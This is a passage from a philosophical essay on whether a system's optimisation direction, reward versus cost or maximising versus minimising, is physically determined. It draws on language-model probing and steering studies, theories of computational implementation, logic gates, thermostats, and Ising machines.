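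[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over the questions. Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The first term pushes them to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0 so that the probe doesn't answer 0.5 to everything.

A good probe might give 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" for the question about cats, for a loss of 0 + 0.01. Negating the probe's weights and constant changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is again 0.01. If the two probabilities don't add up to 1, the losses can differ slightly, but the lower loss goes to the probe whose probabilities have the smaller sum, whichever answer is right. The method can therefore find a line that separates truth from falsehood without identifying which end is true.

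Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both labellings and kept the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would score 70%. This raises a useless probe's score only slightly, since tossing a coin for 400 questions would score about 52% on average. But it uses the correct answers to choose the sign. Scored this way, the method averaged 71.2% over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers.

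They also describe how logic could in principle determine the sign. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" at opposite ends. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the end where the probe puts that statement is the false end.

This works only if we know which word means "and". Swapping true and false throughout a logical system turns "and" into "or", because a statement that was true only when both parts were true is now false only when both parts are false. An observer who didn't know what either word meant could therefore mistake true for false throughout the system. Burns and colleagues can avoid this because they know what "and" means in English, provided that the model represents joined statements correctly. The causal definition of reward gets its sign in a similar way, using the choice of an option instead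 of the word "and".

Later work questioned whether the line represents truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be the model's knowledge. If the line represents something else, choosing the correct end does not recover that knowledge.

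### Many algorithms in one small network

An experimenter has to find a variable before labelling it as a reward. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual methods give a single answer. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively.

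One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both". To test whether a neuron holds the intermediate value "both", an experimenter runs the network on one pair of inputs, copies the neuron's activation, and inserts it into a run on another pair. If A and B are both true in the first run and only A is true in the second, the inserted value should change the output from true to false. The neuron passes if the network's output matches the algorithm's for every such swap.

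Swaps like this can't determine a sign. If the neuron held "not both" instead, the experimenter would copy the same activation and get the same output. The causal definition requires her to raise a quantity, and to do that she must already have decided which direction counts as an increase.

Méloux and colleagues set this ambiguity aside by fixing which activations count as 1 and which as 0, and still found many explanations. In one network with two hidden layers of three units, 85 different parts could each compute XOR on their own, and these had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total. When they started from just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, including some for each algorithm.

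Allowing either sign would make these numbers much larger. In another network, one part had 24 readings of its four intermediate neurons. Allowing each neuron's 0 and 1 to be swapped would multiply this by 2⁴, to 384.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five increased the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the effect was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one. These are toy networks. The researchers accept that large language models may differ, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

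### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers often suspect that a variable is spread over many neurons, so they use an alignment map, a one-to-one function that re-describes a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They swap values among the new variables and convert the result back into activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove the more general result that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

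The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that for every output, each layer has a setting that can produce it. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, at least approximately.

In experiments, complicated maps succeeded even where the network couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checked the order of the names and answered "Juana". Of the language models tested, only the two larger ones learned the task, yet the maps reached 100% accuracy on networks with random weights. A random network contains no such algorithm in any useful sense, so the accuracy must have come from the map.

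The causal definition is too loose if "raising v" can mean any change that some map describes as raising v. An experimenter could then find a reward in almost any network, much as Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object could count as running almost any program.

Two restrictions on the map help. The first is to allow only linear maps that rotate or reflect the space of activations. These matched the algorithm well only once the larger model had learned the task. The second is to require the map to work on names that were not in its training data, and a complicated map failed this test. Neither restriction fixes the sign, because negating every activation is a permitted linear map and works equally well for new and old names. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states the general principle that a correct match between a network and an algorithm carries over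 to any one-to-one relabelling of the network's variables.

The case for linear maps is also partly empirical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks sometimes do. But *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps that can stretch the space as well as rotate it produce spurious results. In one grammar task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

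### Looking for reward in language models

Several groups have recently searched language models for something like a reward and then tried to change it. They usually try to change it by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the causal definition. The researchers asked two models to choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to calculate each task's utility, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. The probe's sign came from the choices, since a higher utility means the model picks a task more often. They then tested whether steering along the probe's direction changed the model's choices, and concluded that the direction represents the model's evaluation of a task.

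They also report a sign flip when a model adopts an evil persona. If the probe's readings reverse along with the model's choices, the quantity is still a reward and the persona likes different tasks. If the choices reverse but the readings stay the same, the quantity has become a cost. Steering the model while it plays the persona would show which is the case.

Intervening on an internal variable can have a small effect on choice. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along a direction associated with incentives weakly shifted models' preferences between two actions in simple games. In two of the models, this happened mostly in games where the incentive alone identified the preferred action. The researchers first removed any part of the direction that merely favoured one answer letter over another, because it could have been mistaken for a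 reward.

Sometimes a quantity can be predicted from a model's activations but can't be used to control the model's behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports predicting fairly well from a model's activations how firmly it favoured one action, but changing the same activations didn't reliably control its action. The paper cautions that the activations may still be causally relevant, because the experiments covered only certain layers and directions. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is neither a reward nor a cost.

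Names borrowed from neuroscience need the same care. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) identifies "value neurons", whose activations predict how well a model is doing, and "dopamine neurons", whose activations track changes in that prediction. The paper offers causal evidence that the value neurons encode reward-related information. This is a weaker claim than saying that raising a value neuron's activation for an option makes the model choose it.

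Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, show how much the two claims can differ. They used 300 conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. Their axis was the average difference between Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. The feedback determined the axis's sign.

Steering towards the high end of the axis made the model more confident in its answers to mathematics problems and less likely to backtrack, while steering towards the low end had the opposite effect. When the researchers trained copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list, that word had the highest value on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. Raising an option's value where it appeared in the user's message did not make the model pick it more often, even though the training result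 looks like a reward for choosing the word.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as confidence in the model's current course, not as the desirability of a word. On the causal definition, the axis isn't a reward for the words on the list, at least when the experimenters intervene at that point. If the options are to continue with an approach or abandon it, raising the value makes continuing more likely, so the axis is a reward for continuing.

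## What the physical encoding fixes

An experimenter who raises an internal quantity to test whether it is a reward has to know which physical change counts as raising it. Suppose a computer stores an option's score on three wires, which are at high, low and low voltage. If high stands for 1, the wires represent binary 100, or 4, and changing the last wire to high raises the score to 5. If high stands for 0, they represent 011, or 3, and the same change lowers the score to 2. If this change makes the computer choose the option more often, the score is a reward under the first encoding and a penalty under the second.

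Whether one of these encodings is correct depends on what it takes for a physical object to run a computation.

### Implementation as a mapping

Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* describes the simplest theory of implementation, the simple mapping account. On this account, we sort an object's physical states into types and let each type stand for a state of the computation. The object implements the computation if its changes then match the computation's steps. For example, a lamp that flashes on and off implements a program that alternates between A and B, with "on" standing for A and "off" for B.

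Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on this account, an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. He was attacking the theory that to have a mind is to run the right computation, since rocks would then have minds too. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, sets out the proof for an automaton that takes no input and alternates between two states, A and B:

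1. Observe the rock every minute from 12:00 to 12:06. Its complete physical state, down to the last particle, is different each time, so call the seven states r₀ to r₆.
2. Put r₀, r₂, r₄ and r₆ into one group, and r₁, r₃ and r₅ into another.
3. Let every state in the first group stand for A and every state in the second group stand for B.
4. Each minute, the rock moves from one group to the other, just as the automaton moves from A to B or from B to A. So the rock implements the automaton.

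The same trick works for other automata because we can group the states however we like. Suppose one program looks for a large number and stores 1, then 2, then 3, while another looks for a small number and stores 3, then 2, then 1. The rock's first three states can stand for either sequence, so the rock would be a maximiser and a minimiser at once. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

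David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also hold for states that did not occur. If a draught had cooled the rock slightly at 12:02, the rock would have been in a state outside both groups, and the mapping doesn't cover what would have happened next. The automaton may also have states C and D that it never visited, and the rock would need states that represent those and follow the same rule. A pocket calculator meets this condition, since someone who typed 2 + 3 and got 5 would have got 6 if she had typed 2 + 4.

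Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak. He proved that any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for every automaton without inputs. The clock stops the object from returning to an earlier state, and the other settings of the dial stand for the runs that didn't happen. Adding a memory that records inputs extends the result to automata with inputs.

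He therefore also required the object's parts to match the program's. If a program compares two numbers, one part of the object has to hold the first number and another the second, and changing either part has to affect the result as the program specifies. Very few objects have parts that interact in the right way for a complicated program. A rock might still implement a single-state automaton, but it won't implement WordStar. Shagrir thinks this requirement largely blocks the conclusion that everything computes everything.

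### One gate, two functions

Chalmers's conditions do not determine the sign. Take an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire, whose output is high only when both inputs are high:

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
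| Function | | AND | OR |

Both readings cover every possible input, including any that never occurs, and both match each wire to one bit, so both pass Chalmers's tests.

For single bits, AND is the minimum, because its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. OR is the maximum, because its output is 1 if either input is. The gate therefore takes the smaller of two numbers on one encoding and the larger on the other. This is a joint sign flip in its smallest form. It rests on the same identity as the switch from minimax to negamax, with 1 − a in place of −a:

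max(a, b) = 1 − min(1 − a, 1 − b).

Engineers can choose the encoding. Circuits today usually use high voltage for 1, but Curtis-Trudel notes that some early electronic computers used low voltage.

Everyday machines have the same ambiguity. Some factory presses run only while the operator holds down two buttons, which are set far apart so that the operator can't get a hand caught. If 1 means "down" for a button and "running" for the press, the controller computes AND. If 1 means "up" for a button and "stopped" for the press, it computes OR, because the press stops if either button is up. Both descriptions are true of the same press, and a safety inspector would have no reason to prefer either.

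The table uses the same encoding for all three wires. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions and no obvious reason to share the same labels. Labelling each part separately gives eight functions, including AND, OR and their negations. If high stands for 1 on our gate's inputs but for 0 on its output, the gate computes "not both", which is neither the maximum nor the minimum. So the gate has a direction only if its inputs and output are on the same scale. This is natural to assume when one gate's output wire is another's input wire, but it still leaves two possible encodings.

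### What the voltages represent

Mark Sprevak and Shagrir think that what a device's physical states represent helps to determine what it computes. Dewhurst, who rejects this, quotes Sprevak's account of the "received view", on which a physical process counts as a computation only if it has representational content, which requires only that something in the process is about something else. On such a view, our gate computes AND if high voltage represents "true", and OR if high voltage represents "false".

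Shagrir uses a gate with three voltage levels to argue for the role of content. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | If only high is 1 | If medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
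| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

The gate's physical properties are the same on both readings, so they don't determine which reading to use. But people using the gate for a task treat one reading as the relevant one. Shagrir concludes that the relevant reading depends on what the voltages represent. If low and medium both represent zero and high represents one, the gate computes AND. If only low represents zero, it computes OR.

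In this table, a higher voltage never stands for a smaller bit. The minimum becomes a maximum only because the threshold between 0 and 1 moves. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND wherever we put the threshold, because its output is always the lower of its two input levels. To read that gate as OR, we would have to let lower voltages stand for 1 and higher voltages for 0.

Shagrir's theory may not help with an upside-down scale. In his theory, content affects the computation only through how it groups the voltages. Replacing "zero" and "one" with "apple" and "orange" would keep the groups the same, and therefore the computation, so swapping "zero" and "one" doesn't seem to change the computation either. Content would then distinguish AND from OR in the three-level gate but not in the two-level gate, and a joint sign flip would make no difference to what a system computes. Sprevak's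 version does distinguish AND from OR in the two-level gate.

To determine an agent's optimisation direction from content, we need to know where the content comes from. A calculator's users decide what its symbols mean. In a system that nobody uses, what a voltage tracks doesn't settle what it represents, because a voltage that tracks how full a battery is tracks how empty it is equally well. A machine that favours high readings maximises fullness if the voltage represents fullness, but minimises emptiness if the voltage represents emptiness on a reversed scale. We can't say that the voltage represents fullness because the machine's goal is a full battery, since that assumes the direction we are trying to determine.

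### What the structure leaves open

Dewhurst wants an objective account of computation that needs no interpreter. As Shagrir explains Dewhurst's proposal, a gate's table of voltages fully specifies what it computes. The two-level gate has one such table, so on this view it performs one computation, and "AND" and "OR" are logical descriptions that people add afterwards.

If a joint sign flip turns "maximises" into "minimises", the two words describe the same computation, and nobody needs to find out which is correct. Whether the gate is a minimiser at the physical level also depends on the sign convention for electric charge. Under the usual convention, it outputs the lower of its two input voltages. Under the opposite convention, 5 volts would be −5 volts, and the same gate would output the higher of its inputs.

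Under this proposal, very few devices perform the same computation. If one gate switches at 4 volts and another at 5, their tables are different. Dewhurst accepts that this is a serious problem and suggests that experts could decide which physical properties matter in a given case. Shagrir replies with examples like this one. Two machines add binary digits, one built from ordinary gates and the other from three-level gates. Given 1 and 1, both output 10, which is binary for 2. Somebody then discovers that, with a different threshold, the second machine is a pair of OR gates whose output is 11. It would be odd to conclude that the two machines had never performed the same computation.

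Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version groups voltages by how the device responds to them. Suppose one device treats 0 to 4 volts alike and 5 to 10 volts alike, while another treats 0 to 5 alike and 6 to 10 alike. If we label the lower range "class 1" and the upper range "class 2" in each device, the two devices can have identical tables.

Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, argues that this goes too far in the other direction and leaves binary computers with only one digit. Take a system with NOT, AND and OR gates, and swap the two classes of voltage everywhere. NOT still turns each class into the other. AND and OR change places, because

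NOT (x AND y) = (NOT x) OR (NOT y).

The overall pattern is the same as before. If a digit is just its role in the pattern, and both digits have the same role, then they are the same digit, which is absurd.

Dewhurst's original proposal avoids having only one digit because it ties digits to voltages, and 0 to 5 volts is physically different from more than 5 volts. Doherty answers that the proposal can't account for medium independence, the principle that systems made from different materials can perform the same computation. A calculator made of water pipes and one made of transistors may both get a sum right because they follow the same procedure, but a theory that ties digits to voltages can't explain their success this way. Doherty thinks this is a serious drawback, but that having only one digit would be worse.

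I don't think the argument establishes that there is only one digit. Swapping the classes turns every AND gate into an OR gate and vice versa, so if a circuit has three gates of one type and one of the other, the swap changes the pattern. Doherty anticipates this and says that a single perfectly symmetrical system is enough to cause the problem. But even in such a system, two things can have the same role and still be two things. A plain stick has two ends although nothing distinguishes them, and a NOT gate couldn't turn each digit into the other unless there were two digits.

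The argument does show that we can't tell from the structure of a symmetrical system which digit is 1. That is enough to leave the direction open, because we can't tell which of the scale's two ends is the top.

Frances Egan also denies that changing the content changes the computation, but she holds that there are real facts about what systems compute. In a later comment, *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir says that Egan has yet to explain how her view deals with such cases.

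### Context and convention

Perhaps "Does the gate take the maximum?" is an incomplete question. Curtis-Trudel compares such questions to one from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks for its number, you can't answer until you know whether to count cards or packs. The pile is fifty-two cards and one pack, but counting isn't arbitrary, because you can still get the answer wrong once you know what to count.

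Similarly, Curtis-Trudel holds that an object implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which sorts the object's states into types and assigns a value to each type. Given a scheme, anyone with a voltmeter can check whether a gate computes AND. There can be good reasons to choose one scheme over another. For example, engineers build circuits with two stable voltage levels, so it makes sense to sort the voltages into two types, one for each level, though which type we call 1 may still be a matter of convention.

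Putnam's rock is then less of a problem. It may implement every automaton, but each automaton needs its own labelling scheme, and most of these schemes are useless for explaining or predicting anything.

This implies that an agent maximises or minimises a quantity only relative to a scheme. If two laboratories label the same machine in opposite ways, one could call it a maximiser and the other a minimiser without disagreeing about anything they could observe. Curtis-Trudel expects scientists in this position to clear up the confusion by stating their schemes. This works if they only want to predict what the machine will do. But if each laboratory takes its own number to be the machine's reward, stating their schemes won't settle which of them is right about what the machine wants.

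Stoica goes further and says that what a computer computes is a convention that exists only in people's minds. He rejects Chalmers's requirement that the parts should match, because a universal computer can simulate machines with quite different parts. In one of his thought experiments, many people send a server encrypted requests that happen to look identical. The server therefore does one calculation for everybody, and each person decrypts the result with a different key.

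The task is to check whether a division of coins between two friends is fair. There are three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin. The server puts all the coins in one pile, leaves the other empty, and finds that the piles differ by 60 cents. Suppose a client wants to check the division in which the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin move to the other pile. Her key subtracts twice the value of the coins that move, which gives 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, so her division is fair. Stoica concludes that the server performed every client's calculation at once, and that the screen that shows a client her answer can't make one of these calculations the real one.

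But the client's key contains the values of the coins, and applying it amounts to working out the answer, so somebody who had the key wouldn't need the server. Stoica accepts that applying the key is equivalent to undoing the server's calculation and doing the client's instead, but says that it still counts as a reinterpretation because the client can apply it in one step. This is not very convincing, because if a key can do the whole calculation, almost any object could be said to have computed almost anything.

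This objection does not apply to a sign flip, because the key that turns AND into OR only swaps 0s and 1s. The key contains no information about the task and is as short for a large program as for a single gate. So we can reject Putnam's rock and Stoica's server for relying on elaborate keys and still be unable to choose between the two encodings of the gate.

### Relabelling a lever

An output voltage can stand for 0 or 1, but a lever driven by that voltage either moves or stays still, so perhaps we can tell what a device computes from what its outputs do. Piccinini (2008) argues in *Computation without Representation* that computational states depend on their functional properties, which we can specify by describing the mechanism without mentioning what the states represent. The mechanism can include things outside the device, such as keyboards, displays, sense organs and muscles.

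Shagrir tests this by connecting the three-level gate to an arm:

| Output | Arm, at first glance | Arm, on closer inspection |
|---|---|---|
| high | moves | moves a long way |
| medium | still | moves a little |
| low | still | still |

The arm moves a lot when the output is high and a little when it is medium. If only large movements count as moving, medium is grouped with low and the gate computes AND. If small movements also count, medium is grouped with high and the gate computes OR. Asking whether the arm reaches an apple might not settle the question, because small movements might reach small apples.

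Shagrir adds that function and content can conflict. Suppose medium and high outputs both represent oranges and low outputs represent apples, but only high outputs move the arm. We need the OR reading to explain how the system sorts fruit, even though the AND reading fits the arm's movements. Shagrir thinks content should determine the reading here because scientists use computation to explain tasks like recognising objects. Piccinini could reply that the arm's movements need their own explanation, which the AND reading provides.

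Both sides of this dispute disagree about where to divide the scale. Even if the arm settled that, we could still reverse the scale by letting 1 stand for "still". We did this with the factory press, where we got the OR reading by relabelling the motor as well as the buttons. Looking at more of the mechanism doesn't help if we can relabel all of it.

Relabelling the levers does not change which one moves, though. In the two-lever machine, we could call the left lever "0" and the right lever "1", or the other way round. If pulling the left lever charges a battery, it does so under every encoding.

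The analogy between gates and agents holds only for the numbers inside a robot, which we can read either as values it maximises or as costs it minimises. A gate can be both an AND gate and an OR gate, but a robot that drives towards its charger can't also be one that drives away from it.

### A simulated agent with no outside output

Suppose instead that the agent exists only in a simulation and that nothing outside the computer depends on what happens there. The agent lives on a row of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7. There is food on one of the six inner squares. At each step, the agent moves one square towards the food, and stops when it reaches it. The computer also stores a score, which is 7 minus the agent's distance from the food. It holds each of these numbers on three wires, with high voltage standing for 1.

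Now let high voltage stand for 0 throughout. Every number n becomes 7 − n, and nothing physical changes.

| Step | Agent, food, score: high is 1 | Agent, food, score: high is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 4 | 5, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 3, 5, 5 | 4, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 7 | 2, 2, 0 |

The agent reaches the food under both encodings. It moves right under the original, raising its score to 7, and left under the new one, lowering its score to 0. Reversing every bit preserves the distance between the agent and the food, and whether they are on the same square. It also turns the score into the distance, so an agent that maximises closeness becomes one that minimises distance. Under either encoding, someone who wanted to help the agent would move the food nearer, if she assumed the agent was good at getting what it wanted.

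Reversing only the wires for the food's position does not turn this agent into one that avoids food. Food on square 5 then appears to be on square 2, so the agent seems to start on top of the food and walk away from it. But if the agent starts on square 7, it walks to 6 and then to 5, closer to the apparent food. On this reading, it always heads for the square opposite the food.

No other pair of codes, one for the agent's position and one for the food's, would do better. A food-avoiding agent that always moves away from the food until it reaches the end of the row will end up on square 0 or square 7, wherever the food is. The food-seeking agent can end up on any of the six inner squares, depending on where the food is, and a code that gives each square its own symbol can't reduce those six resting places to two.

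Codes that apply to the computer's whole state are more powerful. Stoica proves that if a program keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never returns to an earlier time, we can re-encode its run from one input as its run from any other input without changing the program's rule. In our simulation, a run with the food on square 5 could be read as a run with the food on square 1. This changes where the agent goes, but the agent still seeks food.

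We can use the same reasoning to reverse what the agent seeks. Suppose we simulate the food-seeking agent and the food-avoiding agent separately, and add a clock and a record of the starting positions to each simulation. Each simulation has 48 possible starts, since there are eight squares for the agent and six for the food. Each start leads to its own chain of states, and no two chains meet. We can therefore pair each chain in the first simulation with the chain in the second that has the same start, and match them step by step. The resulting code works for all 48 starts, including those nobody runs. Under this code, a computer that simulates an agent walking to its food also simulates an agent walking away from it.

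The construction depends on the clock and the record, because without them different starts can lead to the same state. With food on square 5, every run of the first simulation then ends in the same state, while runs of the second can end in either of two, and no one-to-one code can remove this difference.

Chalmers's requirement about parts also rules out the construction. Suppose both agents start on square 2 with food on square 5. After two steps, the food-seeker is on square 4 and the food-avoider is on square 0, so the code has to map "square 4" to "square 0". But if the food-seeker starts on square 4, the code has to map "square 4" to itself. The meaning of the agent's wires therefore depends on the clock and the starting record, and no part of the computer by itself stands for the agent's position.

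So what the closed simulation preserves depends on the theory of implementation. If the parts have to match, as Chalmers thinks, the agent seeks food, because seeking food is a fact about how the parts of the simulation are related. If only the sequence of states matters, as Stoica thinks, there may be no fact about whether the agent in a simulation with a clock and a record seeks food or avoids it. There is no fact about whether the score goes up or down under either theory.

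Connecting the simulation to something outside it would remove much of this freedom. If an engineer used the agent's three wires to steer a trolley along a track with a real apple on it, whether the trolley stopped at the apple would not depend on how anyone interpreted the voltages.

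## Direction in feedback loops and physical attractors

Based on the trolley example, we might define optimisation direction by where a physical system goes, without referring to encodings. A thermostat is a simple test of this idea.

### The sign of a loop

Suppose a thermostat controls a machine that can heat or cool a room. It subtracts the room's temperature T from a target T* to get an error e, then multiplies the error by a gain k to set the heating h:

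e = T* − T, h = ke.

The temperature rises at the rate bh, where b depends on the machine and the size of the room. If we ignore heat that leaks through the walls, the error changes at the rate

de/dt = −bh = −kbe.

When k and b are both positive, the error shrinks exponentially at a rate set by kb. If the target is 20 degrees, the room starts at 12 degrees and kb is 0.1 per minute, the error falls from 8 degrees to 2.9 after ten minutes and 1.1 after twenty.

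An engineer could instead store the error as T − T*, which reverses its sign, and negate the gain to match. The heating is then −k(T − T*), which equals k(T* − T), so the room warms as before. If she negates only the gain, the gap between the room's temperature and the target grows. After ten minutes the gap is 21.7 degrees, and the room is below freezing. A room that started slightly above 20 degrees would keep getting hotter.

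Crossing the machine's leads makes b negative, because the machine then cools when it should heat. This also causes a runaway, unless the engineer has negated the gain as well.

Each variable in the loop has one incoming link and one outgoing link. Relabelling a variable as its negative reverses the signs of both links, so the product of the signs around the loop stays the same. This is true of the temperature as well as the error. If we measured coldness instead of warmth, 12 degrees would become −12 and the target of 20 would become −20, but the room would still approach its target. Rewiring reverses the sign of only one link, so the product changes.

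The sign of the loop is therefore a physical fact that relabelling does not change. It is a property of the thermostat, the machine and the room together. A thermostat that brings one house to 20 degrees will drive another away from that temperature if the installer crossed the leads.

But minimising the squared gap and maximising its negative both describe the thermostat's approach to 20 degrees, so we can't tell from the loop's sign which of the two it is doing.

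### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used feedback to explain what it means for a machine to have a purpose. Their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits the project with leading Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

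Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, so they also define a narrower class, teleological behaviour, in which the difference between the object's present state and the final state controls what the object does. This is negative feedback. In positive feedback, the returning signal has the same sign as the original input and adds to it. Only the relation between the two signs matters, so this definition also holds after relabelling.

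They point out that a correctly wired machine can still miss its target. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots badly, it receives an even stronger signal to turn back and overshoots by more each time. The same thing can happen with a thermostat that takes one reading an hour and sets the heating for the next hour. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − c, where c is kb times the interval between readings.

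| Thermostat | c | Error at successive readings |
|---|---|---|
| moderate gain | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| excessive gain | 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |
| reversed gain | −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 |

The thermostats with excessive and reversed gain are equally far from the target at every reading. But the one with excessive gain always pushes towards 20 degrees and overshoots, while the one with reversed gain pushes away. Lowering the gain would fix the first thermostat but not the second. So if we judge a system only by where it ends up, we can confuse one that is bad at reaching a state with one that is good at avoiding it.

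Rosenblueth and colleagues compare the overshooting machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more until the water spills, but this doesn't show that he wanted to spill it.

### A definition without "maximise"

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Builders working on a house are an example, because they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest.

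The essay's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly moves the estimate down the slope:

x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the later steps correct it. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but the program as written is less robust than that:

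| Estimate | Next estimate | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| 10 | 6.08 | √2 |
| 0 | 0 | stays at 0 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 30 | −77.76 | grows without limit |

An estimate of 30 fails for the same reason as the thermostat with too much gain. A smaller step size would fix this, but negative estimates would still lead to −√2.

We could rewrite the program to maximise −(x² − 2)² instead, and it would produce the same estimates. If we changed only the minus sign in the update to a plus, an estimate of 1 would fall towards 0, where (x² − 2)² has a local maximum, and an estimate of 2 would grow without limit.

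Flint's definition uses a set of physical states instead of a quantity to maximise or minimise. For the program, these are the states in which certain memory cells hold the available number closest to √2. Somebody who took high voltage to mean 0 instead of 1 would read a different number in those cells, but the cells would still settle into the same pattern of voltages.

A disadvantage of using a target set is that a state is either in the set or outside it, with no degrees in between. A critical review of Flint's essay argues that a utility function, which ranks states by degree, suits agents better. Flint's example of a person trying to make money has no final state, because a bank balance can always be higher.

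We can restore degrees of closeness to the target by giving each state a number that falls as the system approaches it, such as (T − 20)² for the thermostat. But the negative of this number rises along the same path, so we could again describe the system as either minimising or maximising. The path doesn't determine the size of the numbers either, since |T − 20| falls whenever (T − 20)² does.

### A device that minimises and maximises

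Some devices solve mathematical problems by settling into a state of low energy. One such problem is the maximum cut, which is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In the Ising model, which represents a set of interacting magnets, each point has a spin of +1 or −1. The energy is the sum over all edges of the product of the two spins, so an edge within a group adds 1 and an edge between groups adds −1. If there are M edges and the cut contains C of them, the energy is

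H = (M − C) − C = M − 2C.

A triangle has three edges, so H = 3 − 2C, and there are only two kinds of arrangement:

| Spins | Number of arrangements | Cut | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three the same | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| one different from the other two | 6 | 2 | −1 |

A device that moves from a high-energy state with a small cut to a low-energy state with a large cut has minimised the energy and maximised the cut in the same run. Erementchouk, Shukla and Mazumder (2023) use both descriptions in *Self-contained relaxation-based dynamical Ising machines*. They introduce these devices as minimising energy, then adopt cut size as their main objective to simplify the discussion, which they say doesn't change the essence of the problem.

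For a real magnet that gives off heat, there is some reason to say that minimising energy is what physically happens and that maximising the cut is an interpretation. The case is weaker for an electronic circuit, because we calculate the Ising energy from the spins and it need not equal the electrical energy in the circuit. Erementchouk and colleagues derive their machine's equations by requiring a measure of the cut to increase.

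An engineer could also make a single flip here by reversing the sign of every connection. The triangle's lowest energy would then be −3, with all the spins the same and a cut of 0.

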